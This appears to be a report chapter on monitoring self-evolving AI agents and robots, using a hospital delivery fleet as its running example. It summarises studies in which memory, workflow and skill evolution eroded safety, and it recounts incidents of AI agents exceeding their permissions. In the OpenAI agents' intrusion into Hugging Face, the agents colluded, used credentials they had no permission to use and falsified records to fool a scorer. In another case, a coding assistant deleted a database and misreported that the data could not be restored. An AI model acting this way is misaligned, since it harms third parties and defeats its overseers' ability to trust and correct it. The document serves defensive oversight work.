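The largest fall in refusal rate followed a change in a coding agent's memory, without any retraining of its model. The agent worked through a standard set of programming tasks three times, summarising useful strategies as it went. Researchers then asked it to write harmful code. With the strategies in view, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

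In another memory experiment, Shao and colleagues tested seven language models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, giving them records of past actions and the ratings those actions had earned. In an average of 71.8% of cases, the models chose an action that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. One medical agent advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the records, none of the models made such a choice. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, the experiment shows that misleading records can lead models to make harmful choices, but not how often agents acquire such records. However, the researchers saw similar results when they simulated full conversations.

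Researchers tested systems that had modified their own models by training on tasks they generated themselves. All of them were less safe after this training. One, an agent that operates a computer, had avoided phishing websites before the training but no longer did.

In the workflow experiment, the agent initially refused only 36.3% of harmful coding requests. A program called AFlow then spent 20 rounds reorganising the agent's steps to improve its results on ordinary coding tasks, and refusals fell to 5.6%. The new workflow used a seemingly harmless method of producing three answers and combining them into one, but its selection step favoured detailed answers. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer could also be the most harmful.

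Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could build a tool for the first task, which was harmless, and reuse it in the second, where doing so was risky. Across eight language models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The experiment didn't test agents that could not keep their tools, so it doesn't show how much of the danger came from self-evolution. The researchers also offered agents 371 samples of public software in which they had hidden malicious code. The most cautious model rejected 7.28% of them.

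Simple fixes improved safety but did not restore it to its original level. For memory, the researchers told the agent to treat its stored strategies as references, not rules. For the workflow, they added an instruction to consider safety when combining answers.

| Harmful coding requests | Before self-evolution | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
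| Memory: harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful result | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Extra safety training raised a self-trained model's score on a safety test only from 59.5% to 62.75%. A warning to check outside software before using it worked better. It raised one model's rejection rate for malicious samples from 7.28% to 69.0%, though the model still let through almost a third of them.

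How often a robot needs testing depends on how quickly it can become unsafe. Shao and colleagues tested self-training models every ten steps and found that safety fell gradually over 200 steps. A customer-service agent with a growing memory, however, stayed stable for dozens of rounds and then became unsafe at round 60. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn good ratings. A hospital that tests its robots once a month could miss a change like this for weeks, so it should test them after every update that adds lessons to memory.

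#### Replications and mitigations in 2026

Newer experiments support the main finding. *SEABench* (2026) compares each self-evolving agent with a non-evolving one, and reports that the evolving agents are significantly more vulnerable across several kinds of task and harm. The comparison attributes failures to self-evolution as a whole and can't identify which change caused them. The tests are also designed to find failures, so they don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use.

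*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes memory and tool misevolution among its risk tests. It explains that the memory problem arises when an agent saves interactions that received good feedback, whether or not its actions were safe, and then retrieves those that resemble its current task.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents come to repeat a harmful act. After each task, the researchers deleted everything except the agents' library of skills, so any lasting change had to come through the library. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard set-up. Much later, a harmless request for the standard set-up causes the agent to leak the files again.

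The study tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into a new session that contained only harmless tasks. Self-evolution made the agents more useful in 15 combinations, but it made them more likely to carry out malicious tasks in 17. An owner who judged updates by usefulness alone would have accepted many that increased the danger. Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were deliberately malicious, so the study tested attacks rather than misevolution in the strict sense. All the agents ran on the same language model, and agents running on other models might behave differently.

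Mao and colleagues also built a defence called SafeEvolve. When an agent writes a skill, a second program rates its risk and deletes or narrows the unsafe steps. When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve favours useful, low-risk ones, and it retires skills that have repeatedly led to harm. In tests on one agent, this reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. SafeEvolve also records each skill's origin, revisions, audits and results, which is close to the log a robot fleet needs.

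### Four measures of a changing robot

A single test shows how a robot performs on one day. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures that follow it from version to version:

- **Adaptation rate** is 1/Δ, where Δ is the number of updates the robot needs after a disruption to return to nearly its previous performance.
- **Transient cost** is the useful work lost during that recovery.
- **Forgetting rate** is the average drop in the robot's skills, with each skill compared to its own best past score.
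- **Safety-regression rate** is the share of versions that fall outside the admissible region.

Suppose the hospital opens a new wing, and on-time deliveries drop from 5,900 a day to 5,000. The next three nightly updates raise them to 5,300, 5,600 and then 5,850. If the hospital counts 99% of the old figure as recovery, Δ is 3 and the adaptation rate is one third. The transient cost is 900 + 600 + 300 + 50, or 1,850 on-time deliveries.

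Suppose 29 of the fleet's 30 skills are as good as ever, but the success rate for stopping when someone steps out of a doorway has dropped by 30 percentage points. The forgetting rate is an average across skills, so it would be only one point. The hospital should report each protected safety skill separately. If four of the year's 365 versions fell outside the admissible region, the safety-regression rate would be 1.1%. That rate gives slight and dangerous breaches equal weight and includes only the breaches that someone found.

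*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that software agents lost earlier abilities after changes to their workflow, skills, models and memory. In one experiment, an agent kept getting worse at algebra as it moved on to other subjects. A method designed to preserve old abilities reduced the losses.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a robot may recover slowly because the disruption was unusually hard, not because its updating method is poor. A robot may also score well because it has learned to avoid difficult situations. They found no benchmark designed for self-evolving humanoids, so a hospital would have to build its own tests and couldn't easily compare its results with anyone else's.

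### How many tests are enough

Suppose staff run 300 tests on a new version and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For other numbers of clean tests, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

A 1% failure rate would mean 60 failures a day in a fleet that makes 6,000 deliveries a day. Staff would need about 18,000 tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet would average no more than one failure a day. Nguyen and colleagues describe a humanoid that crossed a narrow beam 20 times without failing, which at the same confidence level only rules out a failure rate above about 14%.

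Detecting a decline is a different problem. Let p₀ be the share of tests in which the baseline behaves safely and p₁ the lower share that staff want to detect. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real decline, the standard approximation for the number of tests is

n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

This approximation gives about 240 tests for detecting a fall from 99% to 97%. An exact calculation gives about 260, with an alarm at six or more failures. Both figures assume that staff already know the baseline's rate from long experience. If they have to test the old and new versions side by side, they need about 600 tests of each.

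| What staff want to establish | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is below about 1% | 300, all without failure |
| The failure rate is below 1 in 6,000 | 18,000, all without failure |
| Safe behaviour has fallen from 99% to 97% | About 240 |
| The same, with fresh tests of both versions | About 600 of each |
| Safe behaviour has fallen from 99% to 54% | 10 |

Ten tests are almost always enough to detect a collapse in safe behaviour as large as the one in the coding agent's memory experiment. If the rate of safe behaviour is 54%, the chance of at least two failures in ten tests is 98%. If the rate is 99%, the chance is less than half a percent.

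Testing 240 real deliveries would take eight robots one day, at 30 deliveries each. The hospital could let those eight try the new version under supervision while the other 192 stay on the old one. If staff tested every night, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. If they repeated the test with fresh cases after each alarm and acted only on a second failure, that would fall to about one a year, but they would be somewhat more likely to miss a small decline.

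All these numbers are valid only if the tests are independent of each other and resemble the robots' real work. Sending a robot down the same empty corridor 300 times reveals little about how it will behave in a crowded ward. The tests should also use situations that the fleet did not learn from. The FDA similarly recommends that test data for medical devices be separate from the training data and generally come from other sites.

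### What the tests miss

#### Slow drift

Staff can miss a steady decline if they compare each version only with the one from the night before. Suppose each nightly update lowers the rate of safe behaviour by 0.05 percentage points. Staff would need about half a million tests of each version to detect one night's change, yet the rate would fall from 99% to 97% in 40 nights and to about 81% in a year.

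Comparing each new version with the approved baseline solves much of this problem, because about 240 tests would then probably reveal the change by the fortieth night. US device law has a similar safeguard. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one that has a change control plan, it must use the older device as the FDA authorised it, before any changes under the plan. The hospital should likewise change its baseline only when a person approves a new one after full testing.

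#### Rare situations

Suppose a robot fails only when a fire door closes as a bed passes, which happens once in 10,000 deliveries. A random set of 300 tests has a 3% chance of including that situation, while the fleet would meet it about four times a week. More random testing is a poor way to find such failures, so staff should write tests for the dangerous situations they can think of and for every near miss they record in service.

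#### Safeguards that disappear unnoticed

Robots often have several protections against the same accident. A delivery robot may slow down near doors, detect people with its sensors and stop when its bumper touches something. If an update weakens the bumper, tests may show no extra collisions because the sensors still work, and the loss becomes visible only when the sensors fail too.

So and colleagues studied this problem in software agents whose notes sometimes contained another user's login details. Four written rules told the agent not to use them, and with the main model, either of two rules was enough on its own. The researchers repeatedly proposed deleting a rule and used an automatic test to accept or reject each new version. In one run, the test accepted three deletions even though it checked for harm in every relevant task. The final agent misused login details in 2.5% of cases,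 within the researchers' 5% limit. When they moved it to a weaker model, the rate rose to 57.5%.

It takes many tests to detect the loss of one overlapping rule by counting harmful acts. According to calculations by So and colleagues, a test would need about 200 paired runs of the old and new versions to have an 80% chance of catching a new harm that occurs in 0.8% of cases. In their experiment with login details, deleting an overlapping rule caused new harm in about 1.6% of cases, which a four-task check would have detected only about 6% of the time.

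Testing an agent on more tasks can make it less safe if the tests measure only performance. Safety rules sometimes slow an agent down, and a larger test is better at detecting the small gain from removing them. In one comparison with the same slowdown, all six agents kept their protection when the tests had 20 tasks, and all six lost it when the tests had 40. The researchers proposed most of the deletions themselves, so the experiments show what an automatic test lets through, not how often an agent would try to delete a rule.

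So and colleagues found two ways to preserve the overlapping protections. One is to lock the safety rules so that updates can't change them, as the permitted-change limit does for detecting people. The other is to switch off each protection in turn and check that the remaining ones still prevent the accident. On a test track with dummies, staff could disable a robot's sensors and see whether its low speed and bumper would still protect someone in its path. They should repeat this test whenever the underlying model changes, since a rule that one model follows reliably may have little effect on another.

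Some AI systems also behave differently when they detect a test, so staff should compare the test results with records of ordinary deliveries.

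## Recognising unexpected behaviour in robots and agents already in use

Most people around the robots can't compare test results with ordinary deliveries, because they don't have access to the fleet's records. A nurse, a visitor or a neighbouring company sees only what the robots do, but can still notice that something is wrong, sometimes before the operator does.

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved. The agents were software, not robots, but the case is unusually well documented and shows what each company could see.

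### Who can notice, and what they miss

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs | Exact times, commands and software versions | Anything the software doesn't record |
| Near-miss reports | Accidents that almost happened | Events nobody saw, or that staff now consider normal |
| Complaints | Effects on patients and visitors | The cause, and harm to people who can't complain |
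| A victim's security team | What an intruder did in the victim's systems | Who ran the intruder, and why |
| Whistleblowers | Warnings that managers received, and their response | How common the problem is elsewhere |
| Regulators' databases | The same problem at several sites | Whatever operators don't report |

Logs give the most detail, but outsiders usually need the operator's consent or a legal power to read them, and they may contain false entries. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record to try to fool the program that scored their test. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs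 its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different runs or different copies of the records. A hospital can check for false entries by comparing the fleet's log with records the robots don't keep, such as door and lift logs.

Near-miss reports can fill gaps in the log. A nurse can report that a robot brushed past a patient on crutches, even if the log records the delivery as a success. But if robots pass a little closer each week, staff may get used to it and stop reporting it. A burst of complaints may follow a news story rather than a change in the robots, so staff should compare the fleet's version history with the dates of the incidents themselves, not the dates of the complaints.

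A victim's security team can reconstruct an intrusion in detail without learning where it came from. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke in and reached some internal datasets and credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that the company had a log of more than 17,000 events. But eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company had not determined which language model powered the agents.

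Whistleblowers can reveal what an organisation already knows. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. Outsiders could have learned of this only from someone at the company. But an insider may see only one department and not know whether another has already dealt with the problem.

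A regulator's database can show patterns that no single hospital would notice. If one hospital reports that a robot failed to detect a wheelchair, the cause may be a dirty sensor, but if ten hospitals report the same failure in a month, the cause is more likely to be a shared update. Each report should include the software version, because two self-evolving fleets of the same model may no longer behave alike.

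### How long discovery takes

The delay between an act and a response includes the time it takes to discover the act, trace it to a system and tell the people it affects. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face case gives dates for each of these steps.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
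| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
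| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days after it began. OpenAI took nine days to link the intrusion to its own agents, or 55 days counting from the first sighting in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response.

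Much of that delay came after monitoring had raised alerts. Staff investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages to each other. An operator should therefore measure how long it takes to reach a decision after an alert, as well as how long an act takes to trigger one. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that judgement was made in hindsight and doesn't establish how staff would have responded.

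The delay was much longer in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access occurred on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From the act to the operator's discovery of its role | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| From that discovery to telling the affected party | Same day | 10 to 40 days |
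| Total | 9 days | 84 days |

The figures are ranges because the August date doesn't include a day. The hospital's robots would make 54,000 deliveries during a nine-day delay and 504,000 during an 84-day delay. After 84 days, the fleet would also have gone through 84 nightly updates, so staff could reproduce the original problem only if they had kept every version.

Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay. Known cases also make discovery look faster than it is, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

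### Telling four causes apart

If a delivery robot speeds up towards a patient when it should slow down, a witness could not tell from watching whether a sensor had failed, a technician had sent the wrong command, an intruder had taken control or the fleet had learned the behaviour overnight. The right response depends on the cause, and ranges from repairing one robot to restoring the baseline in all 200.

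| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A part fails inspection, or robots with the same part behave alike | The same robot behaves normally with the baseline software |
| Human command | A control record shows who sent the command and when | The robot does the same with its remote link off |
| Attack | Unknown logins, or a changed file without a valid signature | Independent network records show no outside access |
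| Self-made change | The update log shows a relevant change before the first incident | The baseline version behaves in the same way |

Staff should copy the robot's software, memory and logs before restoring anything, because reinstalling the baseline could erase the evidence. They can then recreate the incident on a test track, using a dummy and keeping the remote links switched off. They should test the affected robot and a healthy one, running both the current software version and the baseline on each.

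| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the affected robot fails, with both versions | A fault in that robot |
| Both robots fail, but only with the current version | A change in the software |
| Only the affected robot fails, and only with the current version | A new skill combined with a worn part |
| Both robots fail with both versions | A flaw that the baseline already had |
| Neither robot fails | A command, an attack through a live link, or conditions the test didn't recreate |

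Staff need many runs of each combination without a failure, as with tests of a new version. It takes 29 to rule out a failure rate of one in ten with 95% confidence.

A software change could come from the fleet, the manufacturer or an intruder. A signed entry in the update log, with a record of the experience that led to the change, suggests that it came from the fleet. But a change can have more than one source. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, agents learned skills from malicious requests, and those skills later caused harm during benign tasks. The log would list such a skill as the fleet's own change, even though an attacker had prompted it.

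#### What caused the Hugging Face intrusion

Before OpenAI came forward, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. This was accurate, but it left open whether a person had ordered the attack. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Until 21 July, the public evidence could not rule out that the model was Chinese.

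Matching records connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the intrusion, among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face's investigation also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The agents' transcripts then showed that they had been trying to pass a cybersecurity test, not following an order to attack Hugging Face.

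Of the four causes, the closest match is a fault in how OpenAI trained and tested the models. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that, during one of the training runs behind the main model, models had probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. The agents left notes that other agents used, but OpenAI had started the training, so this was not strictly self-evolution.

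Investigators with access to the transcripts still disagreed about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

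Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say the account notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions. Their work did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own response. According to The Decoder, METR wants broader investigations that also establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

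#### Why viral videos rarely settle the question

Videos of robots attacking people usually lack the evidence needed to tell the four causes apart. *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, describes two examples. In China, a humanoid robot kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control from his hand. He avoided a second kick and was unhurt. In a shop in the Russian city of Saratov, a customer pushed a humanoid robot, which then moved towards him and made kicking movements until staff intervened.

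The Russian robot's movements could have come from its programming, from sensors that react to contact or from a person controlling it remotely, as Adevărul points out, so the footage doesn't prove that the robot decided to attack. The Chinese robot ended with something like a bow, which might suggest a stored martial-arts routine, but the video can't confirm that. Neither clip shows whether the robot had changed its own software since delivery.

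Videos also don't show how often such events happen, because people share a kick and not the hours of uneventful work before it. They are mainly useful for establishing the time and place, which an investigator can use to find the matching commands, sensor readings and software version if the operator has preserved them. If the Saratov robot had kicked before anyone pushed it, for example, a contact sensor would be a less likely explanation.

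### Indicators and warning levels

Once investigators know what happened, they still have to judge how serious it is. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which the Institute for Security and Technology published in February, proposes a framework for this. It adapts a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. In this framework, an indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is a documented case of it.

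The framework covers general-purpose AI, mainly language models and agents, so the hospital examples below extend it to robots.

| Indicator | What the system does | What hospital staff might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues other goals while appearing to comply | Robots obey the speed limit only near cameras |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to escape control | Robots request door codes only from new staff |
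| Deception | Creates false beliefs in people | The log lists deliveries that never arrived |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Robots stay away from the repair bay |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access or tools beyond its limits | The fleet logs in to the staff rota |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation | Meals arrive on time at empty beds |
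| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less safe | Robots pass closer to people each month |

Every example in the last column could have an innocent explanation. A faulty sensor can produce a false delivery record, and robots may slow down near cameras because those corridors are busy. Several of the indicators imply an intention that outsiders cannot observe, so staff should record what the robots did before labelling the behaviour.

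The framework then grades the overall situation:

| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0: Baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1: Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3: High | A consistent pattern across several incidents, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication |
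| 4: Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5: Emergency | Compromised control, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm, or cascading effects from a system pursuing its own goals |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but may start to lose that ability at Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 a system may already be in wide use, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. They take no position on which level applies now.

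The leading example from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is hard to grade. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. They call the event isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. But they link this pattern of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and three indicators in one case are a sign of Level 4.

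### Where two assessors could disagree

The same problem arises with the Hugging Face attack, which one assessor could rate Level 4. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They worked together to gain access, obtained credentials they had no permission to use and tried to conceal their cheating. They also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

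Another assessor could choose Level 2. The agents were running in an internal test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack. OpenAI calls the case an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events, but one of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot".

The two assessors could accept the same facts and still differ on three points:

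- **Where the incident took place.** The agents ran in a test, but they damaged the security of a company outside it. Level 1 covers only indications that stay within research or controlled tests, so it seems too low.
- **Whether fooling a program is deception.** The framework's definition refers to false beliefs in people, while the agents were trying to mislead an automated scorer. A strict assessor would leave deception out and might count fewer than three indicators.
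- **What people can reverse.** OpenAI could shut the agents down, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the main model. Nobody can make Hugging Face's code private again with certainty once an intruder has copied it.

The framework joins its sets of conditions with "and/or", so an assessor can assign Level 4 when only one set is met. On this more literal reading, the attack qualifies because the agents operated outside their limits and undermined safety mechanisms. But this reading would put a contained incident on the same level as widespread failures. A hospital that adopts the scale should decide in advance how many conditions each level requires, and assessors should list the evidence for each indicator alongside the level they choose.

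### When few reports mean poor reporting

The warning levels depend on what people observe, so a badly monitored fleet can appear safer than a well-monitored one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that failures may go unnoticed for long periods in places with few resources. Their hypothetical example is an aid system that favours fast deliveries and neglects people who are hard to reach. Its delivery times would look good, and the people it neglected might have no way to complain.

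Suppose one hospital has 90 near misses in a month and staff report 60% of them, while another has 300 and staff report 10%. The first hospital files 54 reports and the second files 30. A regulator that ranked them by number of reports would investigate the first hospital, even though the second had more than three times as many near misses.

A second, independent source can help to estimate how many events are missing. If staff report n₁ near misses, camera reviewers find n₂ in the same places and period, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

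N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

With 40 near misses reported by staff, 50 found on camera by reviewers and 10 on both lists, the estimated total is 200. Staff reported 20% of the events that reviewers found, so the method treats their 40 reports as 20% of all near misses. This assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. Dramatic events are more likely to appear on both, so the true total may be higher.

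The same comparison helps explain a sudden rise in reports. If staff reports double after the hospital introduces a simpler form, but reviewers find the same number of events on camera as before, staff are probably reporting more of what they see, and the robots have probably not become more dangerous.

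## Choosing the thresholds at which reliance must end

A stop threshold is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges the hospital to restrict or stop the robots as soon as it is met. Without one, staff who have graded an incident still have to decide what to do about it. If the log shows at night that the fleet has changed something nobody approved, they could spend hours arguing about whether the robots may carry the meals.

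### Four responses

The hospital has at least four responses, each stricter than the one before, so it doesn't have to choose between carrying on and switching everything off.

| Response | What changes | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watch | Staff test more often and read the log every day | All deliveries and all updates |
| Frozen updates | The fleet stops making and installing new versions | All deliveries |
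| Reduced tasks | People take over the jobs in which a failure could do most harm | The remaining deliveries, such as linen |
| Full stop | The robots stop in a safe state, one in which standing still harms nobody, and the update server stops too | Whatever people and simpler machines can carry |

Staff can freeze updates without losing any deliveries, so a freeze should be their usual response when in doubt. A frozen fleet can't adapt to a new wing, but that is rarely urgent. A freeze also preserves whatever the fleet has already learned, so if staff suspect last week's updates, they should restore the baseline and freeze the fleet at that version.

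Each response also needs a deadline, because a temporary measure can easily become permanent. The hospital could require staff to move to the next stricter response if they haven't found the cause within 24 hours.

### Six criteria

| Criterion | First response | When to stop the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| A change beyond the permitted limit | Restore the baseline and freeze updates | The change affects a protected safety function |
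| Behaviour that staff can no longer verify | Freeze updates | Staff can't verify the baseline either |
| Failed correction or rollback | Stop that robot | A second robot fails in the same way |
| Interference with monitoring or shutdown | Stop the whole fleet | At once |
| Possible harm that is severe or irreversible | Remove the dangerous tasks | The harm could happen in any task |
| Fallback capacity about to fall below essential need | Freeze updates and move work back to people | Only if another criterion also applies |

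A change beyond the permitted limit should trigger a response even if nobody has seen any harm. The hospital approved one version and a range of changes around it, and it can infer little from its tests about anything outside that range. The breach also means that a check failed to block the change, so other changes may have got through. Many breaches will turn out to be trivial, so there is good reason not to stop all 200 robots each time, but restoring the baseline is a small enough step to take every time. If the change affects how the robots detect people, they should stand still until staff have undone it.

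The robots can meet the second criterion without misbehaving, for example if the log has a gap or new versions arrive faster than staff can test them. Every other threshold depends on someone measuring what the robots do, so the hospital shouldn't treat missing evidence as a sign that the robots are safe. A freeze gives the testers time to catch up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* applies similar reasoning to the development of AI models. It proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the models, because more capable models have proved harder to monitor.

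Failed correction is more serious because the milder responses depend on being able to correct the robot. Suppose staff reinstall the baseline and the robot loads the changed version again the next morning. Freezing its updates would rely on a control that has just failed. The cause may be a broken storage drive in one machine, so staff should withdraw that robot and try the same rollback on another. If that fails too, the hospital no longer has a dependable way to correct the fleet.

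A robot that interferes with oversight, by deleting log entries or blocking a stop command, is working against the people who supervise it, whereas a broken camera only leaves staff unable to verify something. The hospital should stop the fleet before it knows the cause of the interference, both because it can no longer trust the records it would use to find out and because it may lose the chance to act if it waits. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), warns that containment may not work once an AI system has gained significant control over resources. Some of these stops will turn out to have an innocent cause, such as a software bug that cut off the log, and the hospital should accept these false alarms.

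Severe or irreversible harm needs its own criterion because nobody can learn from such a failure in time to help the victim. If a robot delivers a meal late, kitchen staff can apologise and correct its route. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, similarly tracks only harms that people would feel at once or could not remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a hospital needs a much lower threshold, such as one death or permanent injury. A fleet that has begun to mix up medicines can go on carrying linen, but one that may run into people has to stop completely because every trip carries that risk.

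The last criterion is the number of porters on the hospital's staff. The hospital needs 45 for urgent deliveries, and with fewer, stopping all the robots would endanger patients. The threshold should therefore be higher, perhaps 50, so that managers act while a full stop is still possible. At that point, the hospital should recruit porters, give the robots no new tasks and freeze their updates, because a fleet that it cannot safely stop should not be changing. It would have no reason to stop robots that are working properly.

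### How likely must a loss of control be?

Staff can check directly whether a rollback failed, but more often they have only a sign that something may be wrong and must decide how much risk justifies a stop. They can start by comparing the expected losses from stopping with those from continuing.

Let p be the probability that the hospital has lost control of the fleet. A stop costs C, whether or not the hospital needed it. Continuing costs L if the hospital has lost control and nothing if it hasn't, so the expected cost of continuing is p × L. Stopping is cheaper when

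p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose a stop costs €1 million in borrowed staff and postponed treatment, and running an uncontrolled fleet would cost €100 million. The hospital should then stop when the probability p exceeds 1%. If reserve porters reduce the cost of a stop to €0.1 million, the threshold falls to 0.1%, even though the robots are no more dangerous.

Now suppose that in any week there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fleet has developed a dangerous fault. An alarm detects 95% of such faults, but it also goes off in 1% of the weeks without one. When it sounds, the probability of a real fault is

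p = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 8.7%

Over 100,000 weeks, the fleet would have a fault in 100, and the alarm would sound in 95 of those. It would also sound in 999 of the 99,900 weeks without a fault, so only 95 of the 1,094 alarms would be real.

Both hospitals should still stop, even though about 91% of alarms are false. Continuing would cost €8.7 million on average, while stopping would cost the unprepared hospital €1 million. False alarms would come about once every two years. Managers should know this figure before they install the alarm, or they may start ignoring it after the second false alarm.

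The two hospitals should respond differently to a weaker sign. Suppose a cluster of near-miss reports is five times as common in weeks with a fault as in weeks without one. Such a cluster raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to about 0.5%, and continuing then costs €0.5 million on average. The unprepared hospital should carry on and watch more closely, because a stop would cost it €1 million, but the prepared hospital should stop, because a stop would cost it only €100,000.

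A week without an alarm is also evidence, and lowers the probability of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. Without a working alarm, the probability would stay at 1 in 1,000 every week, which is exactly the prepared hospital's 0.1% threshold. The hospital can therefore justify running the robots only while the alarm works, which is another reason to restrict a fleet that nobody can verify.

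### Where the rule breaks down

#### Unknown probabilities

The 1 in 1,000 weekly chance of a fault is a guess, because no hospital has enough experience with self-evolving fleets to know the real figure. A different guess could greatly change the answer, even with the same alarm.

| Assumed weekly chance of a fault | Probability after an alarm | Unprepared hospital | Prepared hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
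| 1 in 100 | 49% | Stop | Stop |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | Stop | Stop |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | Continue | Stop |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% | Continue | Continue |

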